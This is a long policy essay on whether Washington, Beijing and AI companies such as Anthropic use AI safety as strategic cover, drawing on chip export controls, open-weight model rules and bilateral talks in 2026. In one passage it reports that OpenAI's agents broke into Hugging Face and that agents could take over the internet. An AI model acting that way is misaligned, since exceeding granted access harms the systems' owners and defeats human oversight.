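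The draft's rules on large models are more revealing because they make much more sense as a way to guard valuable technology and promote China's open models than as protection against misuse. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, but would exempt models that are already open and offer automatic licences for future open releases. A developer could therefore need Beijing's approval to license such a model privately to one foreign company, while releasing it for anyone to download, which poses the greater risk of misuse, would be almost a formality.

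Part of the new system already applies to companies. Since October 16, exporters have had to register the listed technologies before transferring or licensing them abroad, according to an announcement by China's Ministry of Commerce (2026). They must report mainly the parties, destination, intended use and expected price. The announcement does not require a safety test for registration.

Eight days after the draft appeared, Moonshot announced that it had removed hacking-related data from the training of its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping the model's general coding skills. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The model lost some ability that paying customers in computer security would have liked. Anyone can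 check Moonshot's claim once the weights are public.

Moonshot had other reasons to be careful. American officials had threatened it with sanctions that summer, and the new Chinese draft targeted the same abilities. The step is decent evidence that government pressure can make a Chinese company give something up for safety, and weaker evidence that its managers fear their own models.

Beijing may go further and introduce "tiered governance" of open-weight models, with tighter control of riskier ones, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. If the riskiest models had to pass tests for catastrophic misuse before release, Chinese companies would lose time and some of the foreign users they have worked to attract. A government that talked about AI safety only to gain on the United States would have good reason to avoid such a rule.

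## American government and company conduct as evidence

US federal law requires less of AI developers than Chinese law does. A Chinese company must file its model with the internet regulator before launch, but no federal law requires an American company to show that a model is safe before releasing it. If the US government were using AI safety as strategic cover for containing China, it would presumably want to look serious about safety at home, and it has made little effort to do so.

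### What American law requires

| Measure | Date | Legal force | What it asks of developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order on AI | October 2023 to January 2025 | Binding | Report very large training runs and safety test results |
| Testing by CAISI | Since June 2025 | Voluntary | Let the government test models |
| SB 53 | In force January 2026 | Binding, in California | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
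| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Binding | Suspend foreign users' access |
| Framework for frontier models | August 2026 | Voluntary | Submit models for government safety testing |

Joe Biden's order required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, probably more than any existing model had used, and to share their safety test results. These requirements applied to American companies and did nothing to slow China, so containment cannot explain them. But they were light, since a company that filed its reports could train whatever it liked.

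The same order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Putting safety and the surveillance of rivals in one document is weak evidence that the safety talk was a pretext, though a Chinese critic could object to it. The evidence is equally weak in the case of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which put its safety proposals next to a demand for technology.

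Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety." He also said that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Beijing makes much the same accusation against Anthropic.

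California has gone further than Washington. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is trivial for a company the size of OpenAI, and Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier. Still, the law is fairly good evidence of sincere concern, because state legislators have no chip controls to defend and nothing to negotiate with Beijing. It is little evidence of the motives of the White House, which opposed such laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI rules in court.

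### A safety institute turned towards China

On May 23, 2025, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican chair and leading Democrat of the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to give the US AI Safety Institute a specific focus on Chinese AI. They called the release of DeepSeek's R1 model that January a wake-up call.

The House China Committee (2025) proposed that the institute assess what the most advanced Chinese models could do and where they were vulnerable, compare them with American models, help companies prevent the theft of their technology, and prepare for possible developments in U.S.-China competition. The letter said that "enduring U.S. dominance in frontier AI development" would need an effort by the whole government.

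The request is poor evidence of pretext, because the two lawmakers stated their aim openly and did not ask the institute to stop testing American models. The first task is ordinary security work that any government might do when its companies are downloading a rival's software. The comparison with American models has some safety value, since a government considering a slowdown would want to know how far behind its rival is. Helping companies guard their technology and preparing for the competition have more to do with staying ahead. The request suggests mixed motives, though the lawmakers may just have wanted the help of the institute's engineers.

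A Chinese expert deciding whether to share test results with the institute would have worried that even an official there who was sincere about rogue AI might have had to pass on whatever helped the United States compete.

Eleven days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI. The letter probably did not cause the change, because the department would have needed longer to plan it. Lutnick complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", so he was accusing other Americans of using security as strategic cover. CAISI's new duties included looking for weaknesses and back doors in foreign AI systems. It also kept testing, with developers' consent, whether American models could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. The administration kept much of the safety work but dropped the word "safety", which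 is roughly the opposite of Beijing's charge that it uses safety talk as cover for other aims.

### A president who denies the danger

Trump's statements make Beijing's accusation harder to sustain. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) that he also called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Later that month, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the day he met Xi, he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", referring to the Department of Justice.

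A government that denies a danger can hardly be using it as an excuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer in Beijing sees a 30 percent chance that the White House sincerely fears AI, a 40 percent chance that it uses the fear as cover, and a 30 percent chance that it just wants to win and says so. Suppose also that a president would have a 5 percent chance of calling the fear a hoax in either of the first two cases and a 50 percent chance in the third. After hearing "hoax", the observer should lower the chance of cover to 11 percent and of sincere fear to 8 percent, and raise the chance of open rivalry to 81 percent. The statement reduces the chances of cover and sincere fear by about the same proportion.

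However, this reply covers only AI safety in the narrow sense. Trump can dismiss concerns about rogue AI and still restrict technology in the name of national security, and Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. His administration issued the order that cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The denial also gives Beijing a new reason for suspicion. If the president thinks the danger is a hoax, a Chinese official may wonder why Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is proposing a system for reporting AI incidents. One possible answer is that Washington wants intelligence, since a former American embassy official had already defended talks as a source of "visibility" into Chinese weaknesses. A simpler one is that the president and his officials disagree, or that Trump says one thing to voters and another in private. Roytburg sees Bessent's proposal as an early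 sign that the administration's public position and private diplomacy are not fully consistent.

Trump's tone changed somewhat that autumn. On October 4 he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

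None of this has burdened American developers much. The choice of an intelligence chief to lead the task force suggests that the White House sees AI mainly as a security matter, as Beijing has long complained. If Trump later supports real guardrails, the argument based on his denials will weaken, and what he asks of American companies will be better evidence.

### Anthropic's memo and Amodei's essay

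American AI companies talk about AI's dangers much more than the White House does, and Anthropic has given Beijing the most to object to. In a May 2026 policy memo, published while Trump was in Beijing, Anthropic wrote that Washington could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by stopping evasion of the chip controls and distillation of American models. In the memo's other scenario for 2028, China is level with the United States and authoritarian governments shape the AI era.

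China's Science and Technology Daily called the memo "inexplicably ill-timed". *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the Chinese AI newsletter ChinAI, compared the company's beliefs about China to religious dogma and complained that the company was unwilling to consider contrary evidence.

According to the memo, a larger lead would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety. That may be true if Bessent is right that Beijing agreed to talks because America was ahead. But countries often refuse to negotiate limits that would keep them behind. The argument would also have been convenient for a company that wanted the lead for commercial reasons.

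In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked American companies to make sacrifices too. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

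His plan has three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, so they could watch training as well as test finished models. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did.

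The essay also urged Washington to keep advanced AI chips and the machines that make them out of China, and to act against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Amodei expected these measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the newspaper that Amodei was contradicting himself by seeking China's cooperation while trying to hold it back.

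The two requests are consistent as a safety plan. If China is seven months behind and American developers pause for a year, China could finish five months ahead at its usual pace. With a 24-month lead, the Americans could pause for a year and still be a year ahead. Someone who feared both rogue AI and a Chinese victory would therefore want a bigger lead and a slowdown. As an offer to China, though, the plan resembles the freeze that Alder proposed to Birch. It asks China to cooperate while Amodei hopes to put China further behind.

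### How Beijing replied

The Chinese government's answer was rather mild. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that, after the warning against fearmongering, the foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called for the "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all". He did not deny that AI could be dangerous. Stan also quotes China's commerce ministry as calling the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. The essay was weak evidence of this, because a private citizen wrote it and the president dismissed its main proposal almost at once.

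Global Times quoted experts who attributed commercial motives to Amodei. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American models to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese competition. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, argued that a company can raise its valuation by describing AI as decisive for civilisation, because governments will then treat the company as "strategic infrastructure". Liu also said people should take the long-term risks seriously.

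A Global Times editorial claimed that the true aim of Amodei's essay was to exclude China, and that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". The newspaper was using a safety argument to China's advantage, just as it accused Amodei of using one to America's. Both safety arguments may be right.

Americans raised the commercial question too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. After an earlier Anthropic call for a way to slow or pause AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American in June that he thought Amodei wanted to "keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

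The timing supports Amodei's sincerity, since he was writing about AI accidents in 2016, before Anthropic existed. His essay is weaker evidence. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and a self-interested leader could also support a plan that preserves its lead. Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators is better evidence, because the company made it alone and the evaluators might find something embarrassing.

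In July, 1,386 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Many of them presumably own shares that could lose value in a slowdown. Their joint request did not mention chips or China, and one signatory wrote that the idea "works only if it is done internationally". These employees, like the Chinese scientists who warned about AI in speeches to Chinese audiences, are unlikely to be using safety as a pretext, but neither group controls policy.

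### The six-week delay

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

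He called the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Six weeks is roughly 12 to 23 percent of a 6-to-12-month lead.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, reached a much smaller figure. In their model, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and by January its researchers should have better methods, so they can make up most of the lost time.

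Another of Amodei's measures would probably slow AI development more than the pretraining delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up while AI took over AI research, the wait would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The waits add up from one model to the next, whereas the pretraining delay happens once.

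The forecasts measure how much the delay improves safety, but its value as a signal depends on how much Anthropic gave up. A large sacrifice would be good evidence of sincerity even if it achieved almost nothing. The size of Anthropic's sacrifice is hard to estimate. Customers may get the next model six weeks late and turn to a competitor. But if Anthropic's research loses only a few days, its long-term position hardly suffers, and a company that merely wanted to look responsible might have accepted the delay too.

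*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment. That is harder to explain as publicity, because those people are scarce and could have been building products. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, which costs it sales.

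*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company announced the delay eleven days after its stock market debut, which raised $81 billion, the largest such sale on record. Announcing it before the sale would have been a costlier signal, because investors could still have kept their money. Shareholders can still punish the company by selling, though.

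Outsiders would also struggle to tell a delay for safety from an ordinary one, such as a delay caused by late chips. The evaluators inside Anthropic might be able to confirm the reason. When companies announced earlier, temporary slowdowns, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

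The delay and the transfers together are decent evidence that Anthropic's leaders fear what they are building. They also show that the company accepts some limits on itself, so its remedies do not restrict only rivals. Mixed motives explain its conduct much better. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still wants Washington to maintain export controls, and he rejects a full stop partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". When his fear of AI conflicts with his fear of China, his fear of China seems to limit how far he will slow down.

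Lifland would go further by pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then negotiating. If the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. An industry-wide pause would use up much of the American lead, so a government that talked about safety only to stay ahead would refuse it. Beijing would learn much more about what the White House wants from such a pause than from a delay at one company, which is almost no evidence of the government's intentions.

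### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

American critics make Beijing's accusation most directly about open-weight models. David Sacks, the White House adviser, charged that leading American laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Reuters gives the charge some support, reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied Washington against lower-cost Chinese models on the grounds that these could undermine their business models. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, wrote that the administration could "create large amounts of regulatory risk" around using such models, which would discourage American companies from adopting them.

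If Reuters describes the lobbying correctly, the companies were fairly open about their commercial interest. They also have the familiar safety argument against open release. Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who works for neither company, made that argument at a conference in Shanghai that July. He proposed sharing models that pass a good evaluation and withholding those above a risk threshold.

Bengio's rule would apply to any dangerous model, whoever made it. One possible test of the laboratories' motives is whether they would accept the same rule for American open models. So far the companies have not all taken the same position. According to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, nearly every major technology company signed a letter in July asking the administration to protect open-source AI. OpenAI joined after a brief delay, and Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic's absence could reflect a consistent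 worry about open release or a wish to have fewer competitors.

On November 20 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the use of Chinese open-weight models by American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash. They called the trend a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

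The chairmen also want the United States to build up its own open models. Criminals could strip the safeguards from an American open model as easily as from a Chinese one, so misuse can't be the chairmen's main concern. They are openly worried about relying on a rival's technology. Their report doesn't fit Sacks's charge very well either, because more American open models would mean more competition for OpenAI and Anthropic.

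The administration has also passed up a chance to use safety testing against China. The voluntary framework that officials settled with American companies in August does not subject Chinese open-weight models to government safety tests, according to China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026). The state newspaper took this as an admission that Chinese AI had become too important to ignore. A government seeking a respectable pretext to shut out Chinese models could have required the tests and published the failures. Some models would probably have failed, since several have done poorly in outside evaluations. But a government very worried about misuse would also have wanted the tests.

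## What chip controls and chip sales show about both sides

Washington has been much more willing to restrict China's chips than to test its models. Decisions about chips are good evidence of motives because the safest policy often differs from the most advantageous one. An official who mainly feared AI accidents might allow China some chips in return for safety rules. One who wanted to hold China back would refuse sales on any terms, and one who wanted American companies to dominate the market would allow them. Since 2022 Washington has both blocked and allowed chip sales, but it has not yet asked for safety rules in return.

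### The reasons for the 2022 controls

The Commerce Department gave its official reasons for the chip controls in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It said China was using advanced computing to modernise its military, design nuclear and other weapons, and track its citizens without regard for human rights. The department's statement of reasons described AI as a tool for these purposes and did not mention accidents or loss of control.

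Washington did not cite AI safety as a reason for the chip controls, which weakens Beijing's accusation that safety was cover for them. But the official reasons were incomplete. Tarun Chhabra, who co-chaired the Geneva talks and now works for Anthropic, was one of the main architects of the controls. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he recalled that the development of language models had been a big focus in 2022, but officials talked about nuclear modelling because it was the easiest use to understand. China did use such chips for nuclear modelling, he said, but "not at the scale that would really be impacted by export controls". His interviewer put the share of chips used for such work at 2 percent or less.

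So the officials emphasised a real but minor use of the chips when they were more concerned about frontier AI. A Chinese critic could fairly call that strategic, but it is nearly the reverse of the usual charge, since the officials cited a familiar military danger in place of their worry about AI. Ben Buchanan, another architect of the controls, says in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that everything in the official case was "completely true" and that the controls made sense even for someone who did not expect AI to match human intelligence.

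Some of these officials had thought about catastrophic AI risk long before they joined the government. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, traces the controls largely to a commission that Congress set up and to CSET, the Georgetown research center. Jason Matheny, who led CSET, had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. By 2021 Matheny, Buchanan, Chhabra and Chris McGuire had all joined the Biden administration.

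Matheny later made a safety case for chip controls. By April 2023 he had left the White House to run RAND, a research organisation. In his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) recommended strong controls on the best chips, with licences for harmless uses of chips "that can be remotely throttled if need be". He also wanted companies to report large training runs and any cluster of more than about 1,000 AI chips, and he proposed research on circuits inside chips that would stop anyone from training a large model without security safeguards.

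Matheny's plan would also have burdened American developers, and it gave foreign buyers a way to get chips for safe uses. The 2022 rule did neither, and told officials to refuse most licence applications for China, whatever precautions the buyer took. But Biden's executive order added reporting duties for American developers six months after Matheny's testimony, which suggests some in the administration saw chip controls and domestic safety rules as parts of one policy.

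But a few officials' backgrounds don't explain why the president approved the controls. According to The Wire China, Biden wanted the controls to be narrow and told his staff to "use a scalpel", but he told them to "go for the jugular" in the broader technological competition with China. Transformer reports that the policy came partly from a belief that the first country to build human-level AI would gain irreversible dominance. Someone who believes that would fear losing the race, whether or not they feared the technology itself.

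Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that there had been "very little clarity and very little agreement" about the goal of the chip controls. She thought people could support a policy because it would hurt China, without deciding exactly what it was for. If so, the controls may not have a single true motive.

### Selling what had been forbidden

The second Trump administration has both loosened and tightened the controls.

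| Date | Decision | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on the best AI chips | Officials refuse most licences for China |
| October 2023 | Wider ban | Covers weaker chips that Nvidia had made for China, and Chinese companies' facilities abroad |
| April 2025 | Restriction on the H20 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell it to China |
| July and August 2025 | H20 returns to sale | The US government takes a 15 percent cut |
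| January 2026 | Limited H200 exports | Case-by-case review, with a cap on quantity |
| November 2026 | Tighter rules on data centres abroad | Licences for chip shipments to five countries and for large-scale computing services to Chinese companies |

Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the earlier controls. It was too weak to be much use for training large models, but its memory made it good at running them. On April 9, 2025, the administration sent Nvidia a letter restricting the chip and raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 percent. China had just restricted exports of seven rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets.

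Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes how the ban was reversed. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang met Trump on July 10, and four days later the company announced that the government had assured it of licences. Officials then said, for the first time, that the ban had been a bargaining chip all along. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that Washington had lifted it in return for rare earth magnets, but Scott Bessent had told the Senate that "there would be no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths".

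US officials had an obvious reason to claim that they had planned to reverse the April restriction on H20 sales, so their account is poor evidence of why they imposed it. Their decision to resume sales is more informative. So is the government's 15 percent share of the revenue, because paying the US government does not make a chip less dangerous in Chinese hands.

Can a control that is for sale ever have been a safety measure? I think the answer depends on the price.

 

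Governments do trade away things that protect them, as the United States did under the INF Treaty when it gave up useful missiles to get rid of Soviet ones. Trading chips for safety tests in Chinese laboratories would be similar, because the chips and the tests both bear on the danger from AI. Trading them for magnets suggests that the administration cared more about magnets than about whatever the ban protected, though this could also have been a security decision, since weapons makers need magnets too. Trading them for money is the hardest to reconcile with a belief that the chips were dangerous.

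None of this proves what Biden's officials wanted in 2022. Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser, told The Wire China that strong controls on AI chips "should not be up for negotiation".

The H200 is much more powerful than the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced near-automatic refusal of export licenses for chips like the H200 with case-by-case review. It capped China's purchases of any such chip at half the number shipped to American customers. Sellers also had to certify that exports would not delay American orders, and buyers had to screen their own customers.

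The department required an independent American laboratory to test a sample from every shipment, but only to confirm that the chips performed as the seller described. None of the conditions it listed required a buyer to test an AI model for dangerous abilities. If the administration had wanted Chinese safety commitments, it could easily have asked for them here. The administration's stated aim was to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI.

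The sales also weaken the charge of containment, since a government determined to stop Chinese AI would not sell China hundreds of thousands of good chips. But a suspicious Chinese official could reply that Washington was selling them to keep China dependent. Lutnick said the H20 sales were meant to "get Chinese developers addicted to the American AI stack", meaning American chips and the software that runs on them.

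### The rule before Shenzhen

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them by renting computing power in places such as Malaysia and Thailand. On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences for advanced chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Renting chips in another company's data centre remained a gap in the controls.

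AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the November 16 rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, except to American companies' data centres there. Foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. The department exempted systems used by online retailers and social media companies, which it considered less of a threat. Alibaba is both a retailer and a leading AI developer, so the exemption could matter a great deal.

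Officials again described the rule as a security measure, meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026). In early 2025 the department had stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip sales and promised a replacement, but it didn't issue one until this rule. During that gap, AsiaOne reports, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used. The administration would probably have moved faster if it had seen those chips as a serious danger.

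The timing, three days before the summit, looks like pressure on Xi, and Trump has used technology restrictions that way before. But the administration was also under pressure at home because Huang had resigned on November 12 amid a scandal involving a Singapore company under scrutiny for possibly diverting Nvidia chips to China, which the company denies. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) also reports that American officials said Trump did not plan to raise Nvidia with Xi.

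Trump described his advisers as divided between those who want "to be friendly with China" and those who want "a blowup with China". He called both views acceptable, and neither concerns whether AI is safe.

### Why Beijing passed up the H200

By Trump's account, Beijing chose not to buy the H200 when Washington offered it, and Chinese officials steered companies towards domestic suppliers. This counts against the idea that Beijing talked about AI safety mainly to get chips.

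China's reaction to the November rule makes it hard to believe that Beijing wants no relief from the controls. Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesperson, called the rule economic coercion and said it went against what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Governments do protest on principle about things they can live without, but Beijing may also have valued the rented computing power, which helped Chinese AI companies without taking customers from Huawei at home.

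Alternatively, Beijing may be holding out for something better, such as Nvidia's newer B30A chip or the machines for making advanced chips. Rhodium Group explains that waiting could bring a better offer because US policy has changed. Biden's officials kept the limit on exports fixed while technology improved. Trump's officials have moved towards a sliding scale, permitting better exports as Chinese chips improve so that Nvidia can keep competing with Huawei. Every advance by Huawei then gives Washington a reason to offer more. If this is Beijing's plan, Washington's suspicion could still be right, because Beijing simply wanted more than the H200.

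The simplest explanation is that Beijing puts self-reliance first. Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025 and released it in July, which showed Chinese buyers how quickly they could lose an American supply. Beijing had shown little enthusiasm for the chip even before then, since energy-efficiency rules from 2024 technically barred it. Chhabra, who wants tight controls, also thinks Beijing has seen dependence on American technology as too risky since Washington acted against the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE during Trump's first term.

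Chinese companies may feel differently from Beijing. Rhodium Group found that they had strong reasons to stay with Nvidia, whose software is much easier to use than Huawei's. So a Chinese AI executive who asks for looser controls is not necessarily repeating Beijing's position.

Beijing could be pursuing self-reliance and holding out for a better offer at the same time. Chipmaking machines would serve both aims, but Washington has not offered them. If it did and Beijing still refused, it would seem much less likely that Beijing was holding out.

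### Should Washington trade chips for safety?

Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening the chip controls in exchange for a safety pact. According to Domino Theory, he calls the controls "an act of aggression" and argues that they did not stop China from building powerful AI. McGuire, his colleague at the Council, disagrees. McGuire was Mallaby's guest on *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, a Council podcast episode about the limits of such controls.

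Chhabra answers Mallaby's second point well by asking where China would be if it had had chips as well as engineers and electricity. Controls can slow a country without stopping it. The more serious problem with the trade is that China could leave the pact and keep the chips. Washington could instead rent out computing power and cut it off after a breach, but Beijing seems to have passed up the H200 partly to avoid that kind of dependence.

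There is also a case for keeping chips out of safety talks entirely. According to Singer, the Chinese delegates in Geneva wanted to get the controls lifted, and an explicit offer to trade chips for safety measures would encourage Beijing to send more people with that goal. Beijing might also delay safety rules it would otherwise adopt so that it could trade them to Washington later. On the other hand, Washington has already let China have chips in exchange for money and perhaps magnets, so it would be strange to rule out exchanging them for safety measures.

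McGuire and Anthropic would tighten chip controls and still talk with China. McGuire argues that a larger lead would let the United States write the AI rules it thinks best and then push China to adopt them. Anthropic adds that a close race makes companies release models sooner and governments more reluctant to regulate. Both arguments depend on Americans using some of the lead for safety. Buchanan says that a lead in compute only provides time, and that the United States gets "zero points" if it does not use that time. He was talking about national security agencies adopting AI, but the same is true of safety. Washington has so far used very little of the time for safety, and it has revoked the reporting duties Biden imposed.

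Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, thinks tighter restrictions would damage the talks. The record since 2022 does not support him so far. Xi joined both the nuclear statement and the military AI pledge while the controls were in force, the second three days after the November rule. Triolo may still be right about more demanding promises. He also objects to describing Chinese progress as the product of "illicit extraction, loopholes, and authoritarian ambition", a description Washington could drop without selling China any chips.

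### Chips and time

Beijing regained access to the H20 chip while the two governments were holding no AI safety talks. If Lutnick is right, it did so by withholding magnets. A government with that leverage has little need to fake a fear of rogue AI to get chips. Beijing also turned down better chips afterward. This evidence counts heavily against the half of Washington's accusation that concerns chips.

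The other half of the suspicion, that Beijing wants a slowdown to gain time, is better supported. China insists on making its own chips, and Huawei needs years to catch up with Nvidia, so a slowdown in AI would help China more than if it were content to buy chips. But Beijing could both want that time and fear AI, and nothing it has done about chips distinguishes the two motives.

Washington's decisions on chip controls make it very hard to argue that AI safety was the cover story for them. Officials gave other reasons when they imposed the controls and asked for no safety commitments when they relaxed them. Some people who defend the controls may still do so mainly because they fear what AI could do. They would show this by supporting a deal that made AI safer but let China narrow the gap, but no administration has yet proposed one.

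## Agreements that require little trust

In 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold regular talks and to warn each other about AI incidents, though they did not trade access to chips for safety commitments. According to American officials, they also agreed on some limits for military AI. Neither government had to believe the other was sincere to accept these terms.

### What the two governments say they agreed

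The talks began slowly. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry said the presidents had agreed to set up a dialogue on AI, but gave no agenda. Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state groups and could start within four to eight weeks. Beijing never confirmed that timetable, according to aisafetychina, and it slipped by more than two months.

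Relations got worse in the meantime. On September 8, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distill American models. The agencies said the companies probably acted with "Chinese government awareness", which Kratsios had not alleged in April. China called the accusation groundless. At about the same time, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

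On September 20 Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent told reporters that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, note that he did not explain how the system would work. Xinhua's account, carried in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), was mostly about trade, with one sentence on AI and no mention of a notification system.

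The two governments' accounts of the year's four main meetings differ in similar ways.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks on keeping powerful models from non-state groups, to start within weeks | A dialogue on AI, with no agenda or date |
| New York, September 20 | A dialogue, and an American proposal for incident notification | The teams discussed "AI-related issues" |
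| Washington, September 23 to 25 | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue, meeting again by November, and an incident channel | An "AI" dialogue, meeting again in November, and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 19 | "Minimum guardrails", and humans involved in military decisions | Xi's call to keep AI under human control |

The two governments' accounts match most closely for Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost the same sentences from both. CBS News reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

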